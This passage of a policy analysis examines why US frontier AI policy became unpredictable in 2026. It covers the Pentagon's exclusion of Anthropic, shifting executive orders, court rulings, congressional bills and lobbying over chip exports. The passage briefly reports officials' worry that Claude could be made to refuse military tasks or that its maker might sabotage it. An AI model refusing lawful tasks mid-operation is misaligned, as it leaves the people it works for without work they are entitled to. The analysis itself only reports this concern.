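| Law at issue | Section 3252 of the military code, with a narrow definition of supply chain risk | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, with a broader one |
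| Was Anthropic a risk? | No. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models | Yes. Anthropic retrains Claude for each version and could make it refuse military tasks |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The designation and the ban on contractors' unrelated business were unlawful | The exclusion stands, by two votes to one |

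The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law to cover a supplier with good intentions, writing that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, and that a company that openly enforces its own terms is doing neither. Bot Mutiny also quotes her warning that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between the secretary's demands and the label. Thayer (2026) argued the opposing side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that the California judge had underrated the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

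On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. In September, the Pentagon was still moving its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to finish by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD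 poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

Other parts of the government kept working with the company. CAISI had an agreement to test its models. When Judge Rita Lin ruled in California in August, officials were discussing the use of Mythos in what she called "an array of sensitive contexts". A week later, Lutnick had Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown on his programme in Chapel Hill. On 29 September, four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion, Trump welcomed Anthropic into the Accord.

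Some of this is less contradictory than it looks, because agencies with different needs can reasonably reach different decisions about the same supplier. A general can't use a system that might refuse an order in the middle of an operation, while an official who wants help finding software flaws loses little if Claude sometimes refuses. The label is harder to explain this way because it marks a company as a danger to national security. If Pentagon officials really believed that Anthropic might sabotage its own product, they had good reason to warn the rest of the government against relying on it.

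But the Pentagon was inconsistent on its own, which merging agencies would not have prevented. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining goods that the country needs for its defence, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. So he was prepared to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that, just after the designation, his department was still pursuing a contract with the company and telling it that "we are very close here".

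The dispute was also partly predictable. In January Hegseth had ordered his department to include "any lawful use" in every AI contract, and Anthropic's restrictions were well known, so a careful observer could have expected the contract to collapse. It was much harder to foresee that Hegseth would respond to a refusal with a security designation, or that Trump would extend the ban to the whole government.

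### One president

Trump's part in the dispute raises an objection to the theory, because every official involved except the judges works for him. The political scientist Stephen Krasner made this objection to Allison in 1972, in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*. Krasner argued that presidents choose the people who do the bargaining, decide whom to listen to and can overrule any of them, so blaming the bureaucracy excuses the president. If Commerce and OSTP have been competing for months, Trump has either allowed it or not cared enough to stop it.

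The events of 27 February fit Krasner's view well. Trump posted his instruction to every agency at 3:47 p.m., before the 5:00 p.m. deadline that Hegseth had set for Anthropic. There was no sign that agencies had bargained over a compromise. Judge Lin found that agencies followed the instruction, although some of those that Anthropic sued had done nothing relevant or had taken only interim steps. The White House itself softened the policy in the spring, through its guidance on the use of Anthropic's new models, and no agency had forced it to by defying the instruction.

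Allison's side can reasonably reply that a president can settle any dispute but doesn't have time to settle them all. Trump is unlikely to spend much time on who supervises a testing centre with a $10 million budget. So the centre's staff got an invitation to joint management in the spring, a plan to move three of them in October, and an informal request to report elsewhere by November. Kupor told Curi that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win the AI race. That may well be true, but a shared wish to win doesn't settle whether BIS should consult the NSA before it writes to a developer.

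Fragmentation therefore explains the smaller, everyday uncertainty better than it explains the big reversals. It explains why a developer may not know which office to call, who will see its test results, or whether passing a review protects it from another department. It does not explain the ban of February 2026, which did more damage to Anthropic than any confusion over testing.

### The Super Intelligence Force

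The administration has responded to divided agencies by creating a committee, the Super Intelligence Force. When Trump announced it on 4 October, he said it would coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. He named four leaders: Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Ferguson of the FTC; Kupor; and Michael, who had written the Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic.

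News reports disagreed about who was in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, named Clayton as its leader. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, named Clayton and Ferguson as joint leaders, and Curi called Kupor a co-chair. Stan (2026) gave the clearest account after the first official meeting, reporting in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton chairs the group and Michael is a vice chair. The earlier reports probably differed because all four share in the leadership. The other members include Vance, Bessent, Hegseth and David Sacks.

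The charter that the task force adopted on 15 October gave it until about 12 February 2027 to tell the president what the government's role in AI should be. The task force's leaders have divided up the work. Clayton and Cairncross run a group on the Accord, Michael handles the incident-reporting system, and Kupor is consulting industries such as energy and finance. According to Gold, the president's council of science advisers will produce the risk report that the task force commissioned. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

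This arrangement could help a little. Officials who meet regularly learn earlier what the others are planning, and the deadlines of 3 December show that the group can get six companies to agree on dates. Clayton's main job as director of national intelligence is also good preparation, since it involves coordinating agencies that are often reluctant to be coordinated.

Still, the dispute over oversight between Bessent on one side and Michael and Sacks on the other now continues inside the task force. None of its four leaders comes from Commerce or OSTP, the two offices whose rivalry did most to create the demand for coordination. The task force also has no statutory authority, as Stan noted when Trump named its leaders, so it can't order BIS to withdraw a letter. In October its leaders warned AI companies that reporting incidents late, doing too little to correct them or failing to take responsibility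 "will not be tolerated", but the task force has no penalties of its own to enforce this. Ferguson can sue companies and Michael's department can stop buying from them, so a company that ignores the warning still has to guess which agency will respond.

### One lead regulator

If the problem is that nobody can settle disputes between agencies, a more thorough solution is to give one body the authority to settle them. The Brennan Center argues that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. Other industries have similar regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has to certify the design of any airliner built in the United States.

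A new regulator would make policy more predictable only if Congress also limited what other agencies could do. If Congress had created one in 2025 without changing the export laws, BIS could still have sent its letter to Anthropic in June 2026, and the company would have had one more agency to deal with. Congress would have to bar other agencies from acting against a frontier model without the regulator's agreement, except perhaps for a few days in an emergency. It would also have to decide whether and how the regulator's judgement binds the Pentagon. Making the military buy a model it doesn't trust would be unreasonable, but Congress could stop a contract dispute from leading to a finding that the supplier endangers the country.

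Mergers have a mixed history as well. In 2002 Congress combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Two years later the 9/11 Commission found that the department's leaders answered to 88 congressional committees and subcommittees. Freeman and Rossi are generally wary of consolidation because it costs a lot and often moves the old disputes inside a bigger organisation. They prefer consultation requirements, written agreements between agencies and joint rules. For frontier models, a useful start would be a published agreement among BIS, the NSA, Treasury and CISA on which of them speaks to a developer and how long the others have to object. It would need no new agency and no vote in Congress, but the agencies could easily drop it.

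The administration is moving away from creating a new AI regulator. Before the Chapel Hill meeting, a White House official said that the United States would press other G20 countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Sacks told ministers at the meeting that a "thicket of laws" already applied to AI. He meant this as a reason not to add a regulator, but companies that have to comply with many laws might prefer to deal with one office that understands how they all apply.

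### When overlap is useful

Some overlap is worth keeping. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, Martin Landau (1969) criticized reformers for treating every duplicated government function as waste. Engineers duplicate parts on purpose, and Landau thought public agencies could gain reliability in the same way. If one team of testers misses one dangerous model in ten, two teams working independently will both miss only one in a hundred.

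The events of June offer some support for this. The classified tests weren't ready, and BIS apparently acted on another company's tip about a way around the models' restrictions. If the government had only one process for handling AI risks, it might have had to wait until that process was ready. BIS could act because its authority overlapped with other agencies' duties, though this doesn't show that it acted wisely.

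The arithmetic works only if the teams make different mistakes, and officials who all rely on the same test or the same tip will tend to be wrong together. It also changes when each office can block a model by itself. Suppose each of five offices independently objects to one safe model in twenty. If any one objection can stop a release, nearly 23 per cent of safe models could be blocked (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226). In a study of NASA and the Challenger disaster, the political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann (1993) similarly argued that extra checks can prevent good launches as well as bad ones, depending on whether a launch needs one approval or all of them.

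The government can have many offices look for danger without giving each of them a veto. CAISI, the NSA and outside laboratories could all test a model and send their findings to one official, who would have to decide by a fixed date. Developers would face more scrutiny than they do now, but they could better predict the outcome.

There is also a good reason to keep some functions in separate agencies. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before passing the reports to the Federal Aviation Administration. They report more freely because NASA cannot take away their licences. The Super Intelligence Force is setting up incident reports for AI without that separation. Michael is responsible for the system, and Ferguson, another of the group's leaders, is already investigating two developers, including Anthropic, over incidents in their tests. Anthropic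 would be sending its reports to a system built by Michael, who called the company a risk to the military.

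## The case that the president's discretion is to blame

Much of US policy on frontier AI has no statute behind it. It consists of orders, letters and understandings that one person can change, so developers can't safely plan around what officials tell them about future rules. If Michael promised that no company would suffer for reporting an incident honestly, for example, the promise would last only as long as he kept his job and Trump kept agreeing with him. Economists would say the government lacks credible commitment, meaning a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would be difficult or damaging for whoever made it.

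### Why good intentions are not enough

The classic account is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. One of their examples is patents, which promise inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage them to invent. Once a new drug exists, though, patients would be better off if any factory could make it, so even a well-meaning government has a reason to break its promise. Companies expect this and do less research. A government that is free to do whatever looks best at each moment can therefore get worse results than one that is bound to keep its promises.

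The same thing could happen with frontier models. A developer might consider spending $400 million on a secure site for government reviews. The site would bring in $500 million if reviews stay at 30 days, but only $300 million if they grow to 90 days, because rivals would catch up. If the probability of the longer review is p, the expected profit in millions of dollars is 500(1 − p) + 300p − 400, or 100 − 200p, so building makes sense only if p is below one half. Officials want the site and sincerely promise 30 days. But once it is built, they would benefit from another 60 days of testing, and the developer can't get its $400 million back. The developer foresees this and doesn't build, although both sides would have preferred the site with 30-day reviews.

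Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller's *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994) compared telephone regulation in five countries to study how governments escape this trap. A telephone network is expensive and impossible to move, so a government may be tempted to force prices down once a company has built one. Levy and Spiller found that private companies invested where the rules limited the regulator's discretion and were hard to change, and where courts or similar bodies enforced them. Chile did this by writing its pricing rules into a detailed statute. In Jamaica a new parliamentary majority could easily rewrite a statute, so the government put the terms into the company's licence, which courts would enforce like a contract.

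Trump's June order does badly by these standards. It limits reviewers to 30 days, but Trump can change the limit on his own, and executive orders normally state that they create no rights enforceable in court.

This theory explains why people distrust policy better than it explains why policy surprises them. In the patent example, everyone can see what the government will be tempted to do. Policy becomes hard to forecast when one person is free to change it and others can't easily tell what that person wants.

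### Orders signed, revoked and postponed

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day in office, in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's policies. The AI order was item (ggg) on the list, according to the legal database CounselStack. Three days later, Trump told officials to review agencies' actions under Biden's order and to suspend or revise them where necessary, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Congress's only part was to receive a letter in March about the revocation, which it printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

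An informed outsider could predict the revocation but not the policy that would come next. The Conference Board, a business research group, noted that it was unclear whether a new order would follow. The fate of Biden's order on AI infrastructure, which he signed six days before leaving office, was harder to predict. Trump left it in place for six months before revoking it in July 2025.

In May 2026 Trump reversed his own administration's work. Officials from several departments had spent weeks negotiating the draft order on frontier models and had briefed leading companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported its voluntary reviews, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. On 21 May, Trump called off the signing ceremony when executives were already on their way. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and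 that it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Even insiders weren't sure why he called it off. *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (Nextgov, 2026) cited some sources who said that several chief executives couldn't attend, while other reports pointed to phone calls from Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

Twelve days later Trump signed a version with a 30-day review instead of a 90-day one. Most of the rest was already in the draft that The Washington Times (2026) described, including the classified benchmark, the clearing house and the instruction on prosecutions. So the departments' negotiations settled most of the order, but Trump's change of mind determined the length of the review, the number that mattered most to a company with a launch date.

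Sacks reportedly warned Trump that a later administration could easily make the voluntary review mandatory, an argument similar to Kydland and Prescott's. The Brennan Center says he dropped his opposition once the review was cut to 30 days, but a later administration could still make the shorter review mandatory. The June order's clause on licensing doesn't bind the next president. People who want less regulation therefore have as much reason to ask for a statute as people who want more.

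Draft executive orders are a poor guide to what the president will sign. Officials circulated one that would have created a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

Trump's public statements in September were not much more help. On 13 September he dismissed safety warnings as the work of "negative forces". Six days later he announced an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term. The announcement surprised his own advisers, according to *Trump's call for "AI Force" sets off weekend scramble* (Curi, 2026). He said the force would "cherish" AI and tackle harms through the existing criminal justice system, but gave no details, which left officials guessing what it would be. By 25 September he was also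 calling for AI to be left "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) found the White House nearly alone in that position. Four days later, he had six companies sign the Accord.

These positions don't flatly contradict one another, since a president can want an office to champion AI, no new laws about it and some voluntary promises from the industry. Trump's general direction has been fairly steady. Since January 2025 he has mostly put the race with China first and avoided mandatory licensing. But a developer needs to know more than the general direction. In the spring the White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but did not scrutinise OpenAI's plans for the similarly capable GPT-5.5 in the same way. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that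 by late June an industry that had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach was reeling, and that some in it missed Biden-style regulation.

### Who speaks for the president

People who try to forecast a president's decisions usually watch his advisers. That was difficult in 2026 because the advisers kept changing, and some still had influence after leaving. Sacks gave up his post as AI czar in March but went on talking to Trump and attending briefings. Bessent led much of the response to Mythos. An adviser's public statements could also mislead companies about policy. In May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government would license models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Wiles rebuked him on social media, saying that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

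Trump gave the czar's post to Clayton on 4 October. Clayton had been a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the appointment put the head of the spy agencies in charge of broad discussions about domestic technology and the economy.

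On 6 November Trump replaced Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff (LAist, *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff*, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force, which had been reporting to Trump and Wiles, was three weeks into its work. Miller made his name in immigration policy, and developers can infer little from that about what he will want from AI companies.

Staff turnover disrupts policy less when a statute defines the job. The Federal Aviation Administration gets a new head every few years, but Boeing knows airliners will still need certification because the law requires it. But no law preserves whatever Wiles had arranged on AI.

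### Judges and reversals

American courts do make some policy reversals difficult. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration for scrapping a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Court held that an agency needs good reasons to repeal a rule, just as it does to adopt one, and that the highway safety agency had not even considered requiring airbags alone.

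Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the test is modest. An agency must admit that it is changing course and explain why, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It owes a fuller explanation if people have relied heavily on the old policy or if its own earlier findings weigh against the new one. Trump's first administration failed this test in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020). It had ended a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children, without properly considering how much they relied on it.

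That programme began as a memorandum, so judges can review at least some informal policies, but most frontier AI policy is beyond their reach. The statute that requires reasons applies to agencies, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency, so no company could demand reasons from Trump when he revoked Biden's order. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from this kind of judicial review, including letters like the one Anthropic received in June. A developer in the voluntary reviews would struggle to show that it had relied on a framework the White House never published.

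Plaintiffs can still bring other claims, such as that an agency violated the Constitution, but these take time. Anthropic waited six months for its win against the Pentagon in California.

### Commissions after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the past century, Congress could also protect a policy from a president's changing preferences by giving responsibility for it to a commission whose members served fixed terms and whom the president could remove only for a good reason. Members of the Federal Trade Commission, for example, served seven-year terms, and the law allowed a president to fire them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

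On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), holding by six votes to three that the restriction violated the separation of powers and overruling the 1935 decision that had allowed it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. *A President Unbound*, an article in the California Law Review, describes the decision as embracing the "unitary executive" theory and predicts that it will give presidents more unchecked power. Dozens of other commissions have similar protections, which are now on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

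The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it upheld the protection of the central bank's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Central banking is also the field where Kydland and Prescott's argument has had the most influence. A politician facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates even if he promised low inflation, so many countries leave the decision to someone he can't easily fire.

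An AI commission would probably not get the same exception. If it could issue binding rules or take developers to court, it would exercise executive power, and the president could fire its members for any reason. Congress could still control how the commission acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that needs at least one vote from the minority party. A president could respond by firing the minority members, but then the commission might be unable to act. Developers could still sell new models if the law allowed sales unless the commission objected, but not if it required the commission to approve every model.

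### Bills in Congress

Trump has tried to limit state AI laws by executive order after Congress declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on those laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace the states' rules with a single national framework, according to *Executive Order 14148*, a guide from the law firm Taft. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money. In the text published in the Federal Register, Trump says he revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry", and a future president could revoke Trump's order in the same way.

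An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the results have been limited. A year later Congress had not passed the override that Trump wanted, and developers still had to follow the states' laws. The White House was also inconsistent about state regulation. According to Semafor's sources, it had given OpenAI permission in May to seek AI regulations at the state level. Developers could not tell from the order which new state laws the administration would fight and which it would tolerate.

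Members of Congress have proposed quite different ways to put federal policy into law. These are the main proposals on frontier models from 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | What would become more predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Make the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI | Who reviews a model, and that no developer can opt out |
| Thune–Klobuchar plan | Require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them | A developer's own testing duties |
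| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Override state AI laws for three years | Which level of government makes the rules, until the three years end |
| House Science Committee text | Create a testing centre by law | The centre's existence and duties |
| Sanders–Casar plan | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators | Nearly everything, though few developers would welcome it |

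The last proposal shows that predictable policy can be very strict, and how far apart the two parties are. In mid-September, Basu (2026) judged in *Washington's AI paralysis* that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year and probably until early 2029, whoever won the elections. Democrats felt the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he would call a vote "if we had the solution" and proposed a summit with Trump and the companies first. Even the fairly narrow Thune–Klobuchar plan had stalled, although John Thune was the Senate majority leader.

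In November the Republicans lost control of Congress. From January 2027 Democrats will be able to hold hearings, demand documents and choose which bills come to a vote, but Trump can still veto their bills. Their best chance may be to attach AI provisions to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him, so this can work when enough Republicans want the rest of the bill.

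### Would a statute help?

If presidential discretion is the problem, the remedy is a statute. It could be short, but it would have to specify who reviews a model, how long they have, on what grounds the government can restrict a release, and how much notice developers get before any of these rules change. The notice period may matter most for predictability, because a company can cope more easily with a bad rule that starts in six months than with a tolerable one that starts immediately.

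Critics of this remedy are right that Congress is slow. It passed the main federal law on the privacy of stored email in 1986 and has never replaced it, so a poorly written AI statute could last for decades. The answer is to keep technical thresholds out of the statute, as clean-air law does, and perhaps to give the whole law an expiry date. An expiry date would weaken the commitment somewhat, but a firm five-year promise would still be far more than developers have now.

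The objection that statutes leave presidents plenty of discretion is harder to answer. BIS sent its June letter under powers that Congress had granted in 2018. A president may also not enforce a law, even a precise one. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to the US market, and allowed the president one extension of up to 90 days. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement for about a year, and no court stopped him.

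The TikTok case suggests that a statute would protect developers better than it would protect the public. A developer could sue if an agency restricted its model without a legally required hearing. But if the law required the government to review every dangerous model and the president quietly let one through, it would be hard to find anyone with the legal right to sue. Congress could protect the public better by placing the duty on developers and letting states or injured people enforce it in court.

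While Congress is deadlocked, a contract could offer some protection, as Jamaica's telephone licence did. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its promises to savings banks after Congress changed the rules the banks had relied on. The testing centre's voluntary agreements don't give developers this protection. An agency with the authority could promise a 30-day review, with damages if the government took longer. But the damages would arrive years later and would do little for a company that had missed its launch.

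Finally, some people see presidential control as a virtue. Voters elect the president and can blame him when policy fails, but few could name a member of a commission. The majority in *Slaughter* argued similarly that officials whom the president can remove stay accountable to him "and the President to the people".

That is a good argument for letting Trump choose who carries out AI policy, but it doesn't show that he should make the policy alone. Voters elect Congress too, and Trump hasn't always followed public opinion. The day after he postponed the May order, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, published a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models for safety before release. After *Slaughter*, Trump can probably fire any official who applies an AI statute in a way he dislikes, but he would still need Congress to change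 the statute.

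## The case that industry lobbying is to blame

A company that wants an executive order changed may only have to persuade the president, while changing a statute requires winning over much of Congress. People who blame lobbying for unpredictable AI policy think companies have noticed this, and that the rules change depending on who last persuaded Trump.

### Capture, lobbying and agreement

Regulatory capture means steering public rules towards the interests of the companies they govern. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines it as the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". That definition is too broad for testing a theory, because it would include a chipmaker pointing out an arithmetic error in a draft rule. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter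 definition, under which an industry has captured a regulator only if the rules repeatedly depart from the public interest in the industry's favour and the industry intentionally caused this.

Most lobbying falls short of this. Companies know things that officials need to know, so hearing from them may improve a rule. Lobbyists also spend much of their time with people who already agree with them. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mainly give sympathetic legislators free research and drafting. So an official who meets Nvidia ten times and then does what Nvidia wants might have done the same without the meetings.

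*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that regulatory capture does not require bribery or even bad faith. The legal scholar James Kwak used the term "cultural capture" for regulators who adopt an industry's outlook because they admire its people and share their social circles. AI regulation is susceptible to this because the people who best understand a new model usually work for the company that built it.

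Regulatory capture on its own, however, should make policy easier to predict. The United States has limited sugar imports almost continuously since 1982, which has mainly benefited its own growers, and next year's sugar policy is easy to forecast. Lobbying makes policy unpredictable only if companies want different things and their access to officials varies over time.

### How companies reach officials

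Registered lobbying is the easiest channel to measure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on it from July to September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company. A separate count in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) put second-quarter spending at $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lobbyists met White House and Commerce officials as well as members of Congress.

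These sums are small for companies of this size. Nvidia, for example, takes in more than $7.5 million every hour. But the money pays for many lobbyists. Fortune (2026) counted 307 employed by six big AI and technology companies in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

Much more money goes into elections. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million before the 2026 midterms to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two main networks as rival camps. The figures for Public First come from two Axios articles, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for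 the midterms* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

| Network | What it wants | Main backers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025; just over $20 million left in November 2026 |
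| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic, which gave $20 million to a linked non-profit | The non-profit said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million |

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, with little visible result. In the biggest fight, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to an opponent who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Leading the Future had done better in the primaries, where 25 of its 28 candidates had won and two had yet to face a vote, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu. That record is weak evidence of its power, because a committee can get one like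 it by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October, according to an Intercept analysis described in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Election money also goes mainly to Congress, which doesn't make most frontier AI policy. It could still matter indirectly. A legislator who saw the attacks on Bores might hesitate to sponsor a similar bill, which would leave more of the policy to the president.

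Companies can influence the executive branch more directly through the people in it. Kupor and Sacks both came from venture capital, Kupor from Andreessen and Horowitz's own firm, and such officials may bring the industry's views into government without being lobbied. Companies also appeal to Trump himself in calls and visits, which the public usually learns about from reporters, if at all. The Brennan Center describes Trump as openly transactional and notes that some developers have given large sums to him or his projects while seeking exemptions from rules.

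### Nvidia and chip exports to China

Chip exports offer the best test of the lobbying theory, because the government has repeatedly reversed its policy on them and Nvidia's wishes were clear throughout. Nvidia, which makes the processors that developers use to train most frontier models, wanted to sell as many as possible abroad, including to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls those sales.

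| Decision | Where officials stood | What Nvidia wanted | Reason the government gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025: BIS issues the diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Biden's Commerce Department and National Security Council supported it | No such rule | National security and foreign policy |
| April 2025: Commerce requires a licence for the H20 chip, which stops sales to China | BIS imposed the requirement | To keep selling | The chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
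| May 2025: Commerce stops enforcing the diffusion rule | Commerce and Sacks opposed the rule | Repeal | The rule would have held back American innovation and hurt relations with other countries |
| July 2025: the government agrees to license H20 sales | Sacks and Lutnick defended the sales | To return to the Chinese market | Keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology; part of a bargain over rare earths |
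| December 2025: Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 | Sacks favoured sales; Rubio, Greer and Lutnick had opposed selling a newer chip | To sell its newer chips | American jobs and manufacturing, with conditions to protect security |

The withdrawal of the diffusion rule is weaker evidence of industry influence than it first appears. The rule would have left 18 close allies largely free to buy chips, barred countries such as China, and capped sales to most of the rest. Nvidia attacked it from the start. Kharon, a research company that tracks sanctions and export controls, observed that Commerce's reasons for dropping the rule matched the industry's complaints. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) quotes the department as saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". But foreign governments had also protested, and Trump's officials were already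 undoing Biden's policies in many fields, so they would probably have dropped the rule even without Nvidia's lobbying.

Nvidia got relief but not certainty, because Commerce had abandoned the rule in a press release without repealing it. In May 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, ruled in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule, subject to the law on sending new rules to Congress. The old rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, legally in force but deliberately unenforced.

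The H20 gives the lobbying theory better support. Nvidia had designed the chip to fall just within the 2023 export limits. After the April halt it took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July, and within days the company announced that it would get its licences, though the chip had not changed. However, the United States was also bargaining with China for rare-earth minerals, and Lutnick linked the decision to those talks. In August Trump also made Nvidia promise the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales, which would be an odd demand if Nvidia controlled the policy.

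In late October 2025 Huang wanted Trump to let Nvidia sell China a version of Blackwell, its newest generation of chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick persuaded Trump not to. On 3 December Huang met Trump again. Five days later Trump approved sales of the H200, an older chip than Blackwell but more than six times as powerful as the H20, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS wrote conditions for such sales, which limit shipments to China and Macau to half of what the maker ships to American customers, according to the Federal Register. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, later pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

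That sequence fits well with Huang having persuaded the president, but also with the president wanting to preserve the trade truce he had settled with China. An outsider who knew what Nvidia wanted could have predicted which way Huang would push, but not whether he or Rubio would win that month.

### The replacement rule

Commerce took eighteen months to replace the diffusion rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On Sunday 31 May, BIS issued guidance that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, even those outside China. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, noted that the guidance came at a time of uncertainty about the rules.

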